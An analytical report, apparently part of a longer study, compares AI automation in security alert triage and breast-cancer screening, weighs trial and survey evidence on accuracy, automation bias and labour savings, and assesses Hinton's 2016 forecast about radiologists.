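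However, the alerts were easier to sort than these figures suggest. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A one-line script that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, outperforming every agent. Writing the script would have required hindsight, but it is the same kind of warning as the one-byte intrusion detector. Only five alerts came from the quieter stages of the attack, including two from an intruder gaining administrator privileges, and the improved design missed four of the five. It still performed well on a second dataset of 337 alerts, where it missed one of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

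Real centres also have far fewer attacks per alert. The improved design escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. If that rate held for the 4,330 daily alerts in the Ponemon survey, and one alert in a thousand were an attack, the agents would escalate about 55 alerts a day, of which four would be attacks. Precision would fall from 95% to 8%. But at ten minutes per alert, people would need nine hours a day to check the escalated alerts, instead of 722 hours to check every alert.

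Newer models appear to do better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98% of alerts correctly on one public dataset and 97.1% on another. The second figure comes from just 35 alerts. Only five were real, and GPT-5 missed one of them, while a system that dismissed every alert would have classified 86% correctly.

### Analysts working with an agent

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested people working with an agent. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, but random assignment gives the trial more weight than most vendor claims. Each of 167 professional analysts sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. Under less favourable assumptions (a less accurate agent and more malicious email),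 they found 3.1 times as many.

Most of the gain comes from emails that analysts never open. Microsoft's product closes the reports it classifies as harmless, and Bono calculated the gain as if analysts had seen only the rest. About 12% of the emails in the original sample were malicious, so an accurate agent leaves an analyst roughly one in eight to read. Analysts with the agent spent 53% longer on each malicious email, but their average time per email across all emails did not change significantly.

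Bono also measured automation bias in the trial by giving some malicious emails a false "not malicious" verdict with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. Bono concluded that there is little point in having people recheck what the agent has cleared. This follows from the result, which also implies that a company relying on such rechecks for safety would get much less protection than it expects.

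Whether it is acceptable to close emails unread depends on how well analysts do without the agent. In Microsoft's internal measurements, the agent's sensitivity was about 80%, so it would wrongly clear one malicious email in five. Unaided analysts in the trial missed about the same share. But analysts working with the agent also wrongly cleared some of the malicious emails it flagged, so at that accuracy the combined sensitivity was 70%, compared with 79% for analysts alone. The trial was too small to show whether that difference was real.

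Evidence from working centres is thinner. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that incidents took 30% less time to resolve after organisations adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for analysts. The paper cautions that other differences between adopters and non-adopters might explain the result. Time to resolution also includes waiting, so it can fall even if analysts do just as much work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research review, describes a ten-month field study in which 45 analysts put 3,090 queries to GPT-4. They used it mainly to make sense of what they were seeing and seldom to make high-stakes decisions. None of these studies measured whether a centre needed fewer people.

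### What centres reported in 2026

Surveys cover many more centres, but they measure opinions. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a report sponsored by a security vendor, covers 444 respondents who worked in security operations. Of these, 79% used AI tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used them without one, up from 40% a year earlier. In the 2025 survey, respondents rated AI tools lowest for satisfaction among the technologies their centres used.

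SOC-CMM, which publishes a model for assessing how mature a security operations centre is, surveyed roughly 200 centres between late January and mid-March 2026 about the value they got from AI. About 10% reported excellent value, 19% good value, and 71% some value or none. These figures come from an article in The Hacker News contributed by Conifers, a vendor of AI agents. Use of AI agents had more than doubled in a year, and about 65% of centres had bought AI tools off the shelf and not customised them.

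The 71% combines centres that got nothing with centres that got something, so it is not a failure rate. A manager whose analysts save an hour a week could honestly answer "some value". Conifers blames the disappointing results on AI features that don't share information between products, and sells a system that connects them. This explanation is plausible, but the company gives no figures comparing the systems of satisfied and dissatisfied centres.

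Scored on the six stages, the scripts and the agents had reached different points by late 2026:

| Stage | Scripted playbooks | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Works in tests | Yes, for steps known in advance | Yes in the best designs, on small or easy datasets |
| Works in the field | Yes, for a few repetitive tasks | Some evidence, mostly from vendors |
| Is widely adopted | Yes inside other products, no as a separate one | Widely tried, less often part of a defined workflow |
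| Cuts human hours per item | Yes, for those tasks | Yes for reported emails, in the maker's trial |
| Cuts total human hours | Not shown | Not shown |
| Removes the human from the decision | For actions approved in advance | For reported emails that the agent clears |

### Forecasts of an autonomous centre

Gartner rejected the idea of full automation in a report called "There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC". The summary in Riedel Networks' *Gartner© Report* advises security leaders to use AI to support people, not to replace them completely. Pete Shoard, a Gartner analyst, defended this position in The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), arguing that complete automation would require flawless accuracy and that by the time a team automates one thing, ten new problems have appeared.

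Machine errors are a weak reason to expect that people will always be needed. The unaided analysts in Microsoft's trial missed a fifth of malicious emails, so companies already tolerate errors and might accept a machine that made fewer. New problems are a better reason, although how long they keep people necessary depends on how well agents cope with unfamiliar attacks. A forecast of "never" is also not useful to score, since events can only prove it wrong.

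The research firm Omdia found that 56% of organisations believed they could achieve a fully autonomous centre within three years, according to Mitra, in *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, on the blog of the vendor Splunk. Yet 84% described their current approach as AI-assisted or AI-augmented. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 40% still relied on people but believed they could manage without them within three years. They may have had ambitious plans, or they may have understood "fully autonomous" more loosely.

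The SANS surveys allow a rare check on such intentions. In 2025, 24.2% of respondents had a cloud-based centre, and answers about the next 12 months implied a rise to 29.0%. The 2026 figure was 24%, and respondents then expected 34%. One such comparison proves little, because different people answer each year and, with samples of a little over 400, chance alone could hide a five-point rise. But Crowley found that planned moves had exceeded actual moves three years in a row. The 56% warrants at least as much scepticism, because full autonomy depends on technology that nobody has yet shown to work across a whole centre, whereas companies can already buy working cloud technology. The same scepticism applies to Gartner's 2025 finding, quoted in MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025*, that 46% of security leaders planned to start using AI agents for detection and response within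 a year, on top of the 42% already using or piloting them.

Gartner's forecasts that name a year are more modest and easier to check. Shoard predicted that by 2027 a quarter of common tasks would become 50% more cost-efficient. If those tasks make up a quarter of a centre's costs, and "50% more cost-efficient" means 50% more work for the same money, total costs would fall by about 8%. Strike48's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC* quotes his May 2026 prediction that by 2028 security operations teams would have 50% more engineers than analysts. That forecast describes a shift from reading alerts to maintaining the systems that process them. A ten-person team with six engineers and four analysts would meet it without cutting any jobs.

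Some of Gartner's forecasts are hard to reconcile. Gartner (2024) expected generative AI to "collapse the skills gap" by 2028 and remove the need for specialised education from half of entry-level security jobs. In Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, two Gartner analysts expected the gap in security operations to worsen by the same year, because junior staff would no longer get the experience that senior jobs require. Entry-level jobs could become easier to get while experts become scarcer, but a gap can't both collapse and worsen. The second forecast at least comes with a mechanism, which Bainbridge described in 1983.

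### Why agents may do better than scripts

The strongest reason to expect a different outcome is that agents address the fault that made SOAR fail. They choose their steps as they go, so a new type of alert does not need a new script, and they can write and repair playbooks for the alerts that suit a fixed procedure. Cost no longer looks like a serious barrier either. Handling 4,330 alerts a day at 11 cents each would cost about $172,000 a year, while Insight estimates that running a round-the-clock centre costs $1 million to $4 million.

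The evidence is also ageing quickly. Even a test published in October 2026 used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, so its results are little guide to the best models of that month. In the same test, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1 when the researchers used it in their improved design. Centres that answered the SOC-CMM survey in early 2026 were judging tools they had bought earlier and often had not adapted, so a low score is weak evidence about the tools on sale by the end of the year.

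Some of SOAR's other difficulties don't depend on how capable the software is. If nobody recorded an administrator's permission to work on a server last night, an agent can't tell from the logs that the work was allowed. Tsegai and colleagues list account roles, approved maintenance and the purpose of each machine among the things their system would need to know, and someone has to keep that information current. Another difficulty is how much authority to give the software. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review of high-impact decisions, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anton Chuvakin, a former Gartner analyst, classed autonomous response to intrusions as "plausible but risky".

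The handling of suspicious emails reported by users shows how automation may spread under these conditions. It was first a showcase for SOAR, then a built-in feature of other products, and is now a task in which an agent closes cases that no person reads. The steps are repetitive, most of the evidence is in the email itself, and one mistake is seldom catastrophic. Other alerts with those properties will probably be automated in the same way within a few years. Disconnecting a hospital's servers because an agent suspects an intruder has none of those properties. A centre that still needs people awake at night to make that decision is not autonomous, even if they read very few alerts.

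## Reading mammograms: computer-aided detection from 1998 and AI readers from 2021

Breast screening is one of the best-measured kinds of monitoring work. Doctors learn about many of their mistakes because cancer registries record the tumours that surface later, whereas security teams seldom find out which of the alerts they closed were real attacks.

Health services have automated mammogram reading twice, with opposite results. The software that US clinics adopted after 1998 did not make radiologists more accurate, and it gave them extra marks to check. The AI systems that Scandinavian programmes began using in 2021 cut the number of readings by a third or more, and the programmes found more cancers than before.

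### How screening works

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every one to three years. A radiologist checks the images, usually two of each breast, for signs of cancer. If something looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue to test for cancer. Only about five in every thousand women screened turn out to have cancer, so most recalls are false alarms.

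Reading a mammogram takes one to three minutes, according to *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), a talk by the head of the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region. Vejborg says one recall examination takes as long as 30 to 50 readings, so software that saves readings but causes many extra recalls can take up more of radiologists' time overall.

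In the US, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. European programmes mostly use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a consensus discussion settles doubtful cases. Double reading finds 4% to 14% more cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008), but it doubles the labour spent on images that are nearly all normal (Yao and Chae, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, 2026).

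An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Some of these tumours grew quickly after the mammogram, but radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers at the time, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Counting interval cancers is the closest a programme can come to counting the cancers it missed, and it has to wait about two years for the count.

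### Software that marked suspicious spots

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searched mammograms for patterns such as dense masses and specks of calcium and marked them on the image. The radiologist usually read the mammogram first, then turned on the marks and looked again at each marked spot. This second look was meant to help a tired or hurried radiologist notice a subtle cancer missed on the first.

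The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists were using it on less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures and found that the share had reached 83% by 2012 in a group of US registries. Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

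Most of the early support for CAD came from laboratory studies of how many cancers it marked on selected mammograms. It marked a large share of them, but also a great deal of normal tissue. On the most optimistic view that Lehman and colleagues considered, a radiologist using CAD would find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women but would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to do so.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of over 222,000 women at 43 US facilities, seven of which used CAD. An accompanying editorial called it the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening to date. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reported that specificity, the share of harmless scans that a reader correctly passes, fell from 90.2% to 87.2% with the software, so false alarms rose from 9.8% to 12.8% of harmless scans. Biopsies increased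 by 19.7%, and the cancer detection rate did not change. According to MDedge's *Computer-aided detection cut mammogram accuracy*, Fenton's team also said that clinics had adopted CAD quickly on "tentative" evidence, partly because regulators had approved it and insurers paid for it.

Fenton's later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found less harm from CAD. At facilities that introduced it, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The smaller harm partly supports the argument that radiologists had been learning to use CAD, but sensitivity still did not improve.

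Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations in both groups. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results were similar when the analysis left out each radiologist's first year with CAD. The only increase with CAD was in the detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so.

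The most worrying result concerned 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They found 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53). In a press release from the Group Health Research Institute, Lehman suggested that radiologists may come to depend on the software's marks and ignore suspicious areas that have none, which would be automation bias.

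But the evidence for this harm is weaker than the evidence that CAD did not help, a finding that held up in three large studies. The evidence for harm comes from a subgroup, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.29 to 0.97) only just excludes no effect. Clinics may also have used CAD more often on difficult cases.

### A more favourable trial in England

CAD did much better in the CADET II trial, which Fiona Gilbert's team reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). The trial enrolled 31,057 women at three English centres. Most had their mammograms read both by two readers and by a single reader with CAD. Of 227 cancers, the pairs of readers found 199 and the single readers with CAD found 198. The single readers with CAD recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%.

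In the US, CAD assisted the only radiologist who read the mammogram, so it was useful only if it helped find more cancers. In the English trial, it replaced a second reader and only had to do about as well as that reader. For every 1,000 women, it would have saved 1,000 readings and caused about five more recalls. By Vejborg's later Danish estimate, one recall is equivalent to 30 to 50 readings, so those recalls would have offset 150 to 250 of the readings saved. Gilbert told AuntMinnie that another reader should arbitrate before a recall to keep the recall rate down.

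That explanation does not account for why the US studies did not find that CAD helped single readers. If a second reader finds more cancers than one reader alone, and CAD matched the second reader, CAD should have helped them. One possible reason is that US radiologists already recalled about 9% of women, so they were acting on many of the doubtful spots that a second look might have brought up. Readers in a trial may also have paid more attention to CAD's marks than radiologists did on an ordinary working day. The English evidence was also mixed. *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* (Ridley, 2005) reported that in an earlier trial with 6,111 women, CAD increased the sensitivity of single reading by 1.3%, while a second reader increased it by 8.2%.

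### From marks to risk scores

The newer systems learn what cancer looks like from very large collections of mammograms with known outcomes, whereas CAD's programmers largely chose which visual features to look for. The newer systems also produce a risk score for the whole examination, which a screening programme can use to decide how much human attention each woman's images receive. CAD's marks could not be used this way because they appeared on nearly every image.

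*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three ways to use such software. It can replace one of two radiologists as an independent reader, triage examinations by how likely they are to contain cancer, or advise the radiologist during the reading, much as CAD did. Hospitals often combine these uses.

### The MASAI trial

Researchers in southwest Sweden tested triage and assistance together in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

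Software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists were told to turn on these marks only at the end of their own reading, and to recall any woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed to score 342 examinations, so two radiologists read each of those.

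7.2% of examinations scored 10. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, the reduction could not have been much more than half.

| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
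| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 25.5% to 30.5%.

The last three rows come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026. The interval-cancer comparison was a non-inferiority test. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the standard rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).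 The upper limit is just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed.

But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer nevertheless reported a 12% reduction, treating the central estimate as an established effect.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for part of that gap. If it doesn't, many of the extra cancers would have surfaced after more than two years, or never, if screening had missed them.

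Finding a tumour several years early may save a woman's life if it is dangerous, but leads only to unnecessary treatment if it is harmless. The evidence is mixed on which happened more often. Both groups had three low-grade in situ cancers, which are among the least likely to do harm. But the biggest increase among invasive cancers was in the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds with the same women should help settle the question.

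Other hospitals may not get the same results. The trial used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, most of the radiologists were experienced, and Swedish radiologists already recall few women.

### An AI system as one of the readers

A hospital in Stockholm tested AI as an independent reader in a study called ScreenTrustCAD. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then calculate what each combination of readers would have found.

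| Readers | Examinations flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

A radiologist paired with the AI system did slightly better than two radiologists because the AI system and the radiologists missed different cancers. Of the 269 cancers, the AI system flagged 19 that neither radiologist flagged, and the two radiologists flagged 23 that the AI system did not.

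AI alone found four fewer cancers and led to 47% fewer recalls, but "alone" applies only to the first reading. Radiologists still decided on every examination that the system flagged, though they would not have seen the other 94%. The study cannot show how many interval cancers this would cause, because two radiologists actually read every woman's images. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs, but the funders had no part in the design or analysis.

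Both Swedish studies took place inside the ordinary screening programme, and the software's output affected which women doctors recalled. In that respect they resembled routine use more than the laboratory tests of CAD did.

### Routine use in Denmark

Denmark's Capital Region made AI part of its regular screening on 18 November 2021, before MASAI had produced any results. The AI system is the first reader of low-risk examinations, and one radiologist is the second. Two radiologists read the rest, with AI assistance. Vejborg stresses that a radiologist always makes the decision.

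In the first eleven months, the AI system was the first reader of 66.9% of examinations, which reduced radiologists' readings by 33.5%. The share of women in whom the programme found cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. Over a slightly longer period, the recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%. These figures compare one period with another, so something other than AI may have contributed, such as a longer gap between screenings, which gives tumours more time to grow. When Vejborg compared women with similar gaps, detection was higher with AI in all three groups, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. The programme had not yet published its data on interval cancers.

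The Danish figures also indicate how much the remaining radiologist contributes. Among 53,438 low-risk examinations, radiologists recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers. That is one cancer for about every 3,800 readings, or about 65 to 190 hours of work at one to three minutes per reading. If the programme found cancer in 0.82% of women throughout, those 14 were about 2% of all the cancers it found.

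All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. Radiologists could see the older images, but the AI system could not. Giving the system those images may not be enough. In a Norwegian study of a different AI system that Yao and Chae discuss, adding earlier scans did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Whether software can read without a radiologist

Before the Danish programme introduced AI, its researchers simulated complete automation on the past examinations of 114,421 women. When set to find as many cancers as experienced radiologists did, the software would have caused 5,825 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' 2,107. Automation would have saved the roughly 229,000 readings that double reading required. But if each recall takes as much time as 30 to 50 readings, the 3,718 additional false alarms would have used up between half and four-fifths of the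 time saved. The simulation used an older version of the software than the programme uses now, so a new simulation might give better results.

The Stockholm study avoided this problem by having radiologists check whatever the AI system flagged. A Norwegian proposal has the same structure. Yao and Chae report that in a retrospective study of 30,724 examinations with a three-dimensional form of mammography, sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist could have reduced human reading by about 70%. It would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A health service could reasonably decide to accept this small number of misses because the radiologists' time would prevent more harm elsewhere. Dembrower and colleagues note that it would also have to settle who is medically responsible for images that no doctor has seen.

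British researchers have been more cautious. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from the National Health Service. The system found 54.1% of cancers, and the first human reader found 43.7%. Both figures are low because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the mammogram. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the system cut reading time by 32%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care. Current mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging. The threshold in the Stockholm study had also behaved differently than old images had suggested. Someone has to keep checking for such changes, which adds to the hours needed to maintain any automated monitor.

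On 23 November 2026, Cambridge University announced the start of EDITH, which it described as the largest trial of its kind. Nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will read every mammogram. Zhang (2026) reported in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that some mammograms may need only one radiologist instead of two if the trial succeeds, but that the health service will change its procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice. Fiona Gilbert, one of the trial's leaders, tested a replacement for the second reader in CADET II eighteen years earlier. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

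So the largest trial of late 2026 still tests only whether the second reader can be removed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to let AI replace the radiologist altogether. One reason is that accuracy varies between settings. The review measures accuracy as the probability that the software scores a mammogram with cancer higher than one without. The average across studies was 0.89, but the plausible range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. At the lower end, the software would be far too inaccurate to work alone, so each programme has to test it on its own patients.

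### What radiologists do with the software's advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests radiologists find it hard to disagree with the software. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had written these ratings themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

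Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The ratings were on a scale, so a wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer. The advice was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

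By contrast, radiologists in MASAI often overruled alarms. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Hernström and colleagues credit this with keeping false alarms low. People may find it easier to dismiss an alarm than to question an all-clear, because they can check an alarm by inspecting one spot but have to search the whole image again to check an all-clear. This fits Lehman's explanation that radiologists missed cancers because they overlooked areas without a mark. It also fits the phishing trial in which analysts accepted false all-clears.

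MASAI's designers took account of automation bias in two ways. They hid the marks until the end of the reading, so radiologists first had to search for themselves. But they deliberately showed the risk score from the start, so that radiologists would be less suspicious of low-risk images, to avoid false alarms, and more alert with high-risk ones. Using automation bias this way helps as long as the scores are good, but it also means that the single radiologist who reads a low-risk mammogram is not a fully independent check on the score.

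### Why the second attempt went better

The table scores both attempts on the six stages.

| Stage | CAD in the US | AI readers in European screening |
|---|---|---|
| Works in tests | Yes, on selected mammograms | Yes |
| Works in the field | No gain in accuracy | Yes, in one randomised trial and one regional programme |
| Is widely adopted | Yes, 83% of screening mammograms in US registries by 2012 | In some programmes |
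| Cuts human hours per item | No, it added marks to check | Yes, 33% to 44% fewer readings |
| Cuts total human hours | No | Probably for reading, not shown for whole departments |
| Removes the human from the decision | No | No |

Reducing the work of reading each mammogram is likely to reduce the total work of reading, because the number of mammograms depends mostly on how many women a programme invites.

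The software has clearly improved. Even if CAD had marked every cancer, at most about 0.3% of its marks would have been on one. In the Stockholm study, 7.8% of the examinations flagged by the AI system led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 6.1% of those flagged by two radiologists. The comparison with CAD is rough because a mark and an examination are different units, but the difference is very large. CAD made thousands of false marks for each useful one, so radiologists had the same reason to ignore its marks as Axelsson's security officer had to ignore alarms.

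Better software is probably not the whole explanation, because CADET II got a good result from the old kind. In both that English trial and the Scandinavian programmes, the software took over a reading that a second person would otherwise have done. This saved labour, and because a radiologist still read every mammogram, mistakes by the software were less dangerous. US clinics had no second reader to replace. Most other monitoring work doesn't have one either, which limits how far the Scandinavian savings will carry over. Nobody has compared old and new software in the same role at the same hospitals, which would separate the effect of better software from the effect of its role.

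The incentives to use the software also differed. Medicare paid extra for each mammogram that a clinic read with CAD, whether or not the software helped. The steep rise in use after 2002 therefore shows that the payment encouraged adoption, but it is little evidence that the software was useful. The Danish programme aimed to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable, so it would have had little reason to keep a system that failed to do so.

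Buyers of CAD and of AI readers also had different evidence in advance. The evidence for CAD was mainly the share of cancers it marked on selected images, which didn't show how radiologists would respond or what harm false marks would do. Fenton's first field study appeared nine years after approval, when clinics already owned the equipment and were earning money from it. The Danish programme also went ahead without a randomised trial, but it first simulated its planned procedure on unselected examinations of 114,421 of its own patients, with two years of follow-up to count interval cancers. Sensitivity in the simulation was 69.7% with AI and 70.8% without, and false alarms fell by a quarter. US clinics could have run a similar check on their own records before 2002, at very little cost compared with the $400 million a year spent on CAD.

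## The 2016 forecast that radiologists would be replaced

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of large neural networks on examples), told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added, in The New Republic's wording, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." According to a commenter's paraphrase in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, his reason was that software can get a lot more experience than a doctor.

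The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that software would take over diagnosis from images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans patients would need and who may legally sign a report. The prediction and the advice therefore need separate scores, at the end of 2021 and again at the end of 2026.

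### Whether software reads better

By 2021, the prediction had come true only for detecting single findings in tests. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2017 a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most products answered one question about one type of image, and their accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a different hospital. No software came close to reading the full range of scans that radiologists read.

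The evidence ten years after the forecast is much stronger. In September 2026 the journal *Science* published a paper on RADAR, a model that looks for 146 findings on CT scans of the abdomen. Alibaba's research academy built it with a hospital in Hangzhou. The engineers had watched radiologists check an abdomen one organ at a time, so they trained the model to match each organ on a scan with the part of the written report that described it. This spared them from labelling images by hand. Each of their earlier models had covered one disease and taken at least two or three years of collecting cases, labelling, training and testing. RADAR was more accurate on average than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). In their own summary, *RADAR*, the developers describe the result more modestly as matching human experts.

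The probability that RADAR scores a scan with a given finding above one without it averaged 0.913 in internal tests and about 0.895 at eight other centres, a smaller drop than earlier products had. Someone would still have to sort many false flags from real findings. If the scores follow normal distributions, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate for each finding would catch about 61% of real cases, and a healthy abdomen would get about seven false flags across the 146 findings.

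General-purpose chatbots have improved even faster, though from a low starting point. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested doctors and AI models on 50 difficult cases. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, from the same team, reported that a model had overtaken the trainees.

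In 2026 they released a 200-case version that is harder to game and deducts points for confident wrong answers. Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone.

AI agents are still much better at recording an abnormality than at finding one. *ABRA* (2026) tested them on the kind of software radiologists use to view and annotate scans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 on annotation when the test supplied the findings and 0.02 when it had to find the lesions itself. The best of the ten models scored 0.25 on the harder version.

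Hinton's first claim had not come true after five years but was partly true after ten. Specialised software now matches or beats most radiologists in tests on a growing range of images, and AI readers have done well in routine breast screening, but nobody has shown that AI can match radiologists on everything they read.

### Jobs, pay and vacancies

The second claim was much less accurate. The number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 the recruiting platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 open positions, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. The national growth figure is a better guide than the Mayo Clinic's growth, which articles about the forecast often cite, because a famous hospital can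 attract doctors from elsewhere. The number of radiologists there rose from about 260 to more than 400, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

Pay is a better test of demand than headcount. The forum post *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* points out that the supply of radiologists is limited, so a fall in demand might lower their pay without reducing their number. Medscape, a medical news site that surveys doctors, put their average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa gives $520,000, which is probably the previous year's figure, since $571,000 without the 9% rise is about $524,000. Mousa's figure is 48% higher than average pay in 2015, but US consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was about 11%.

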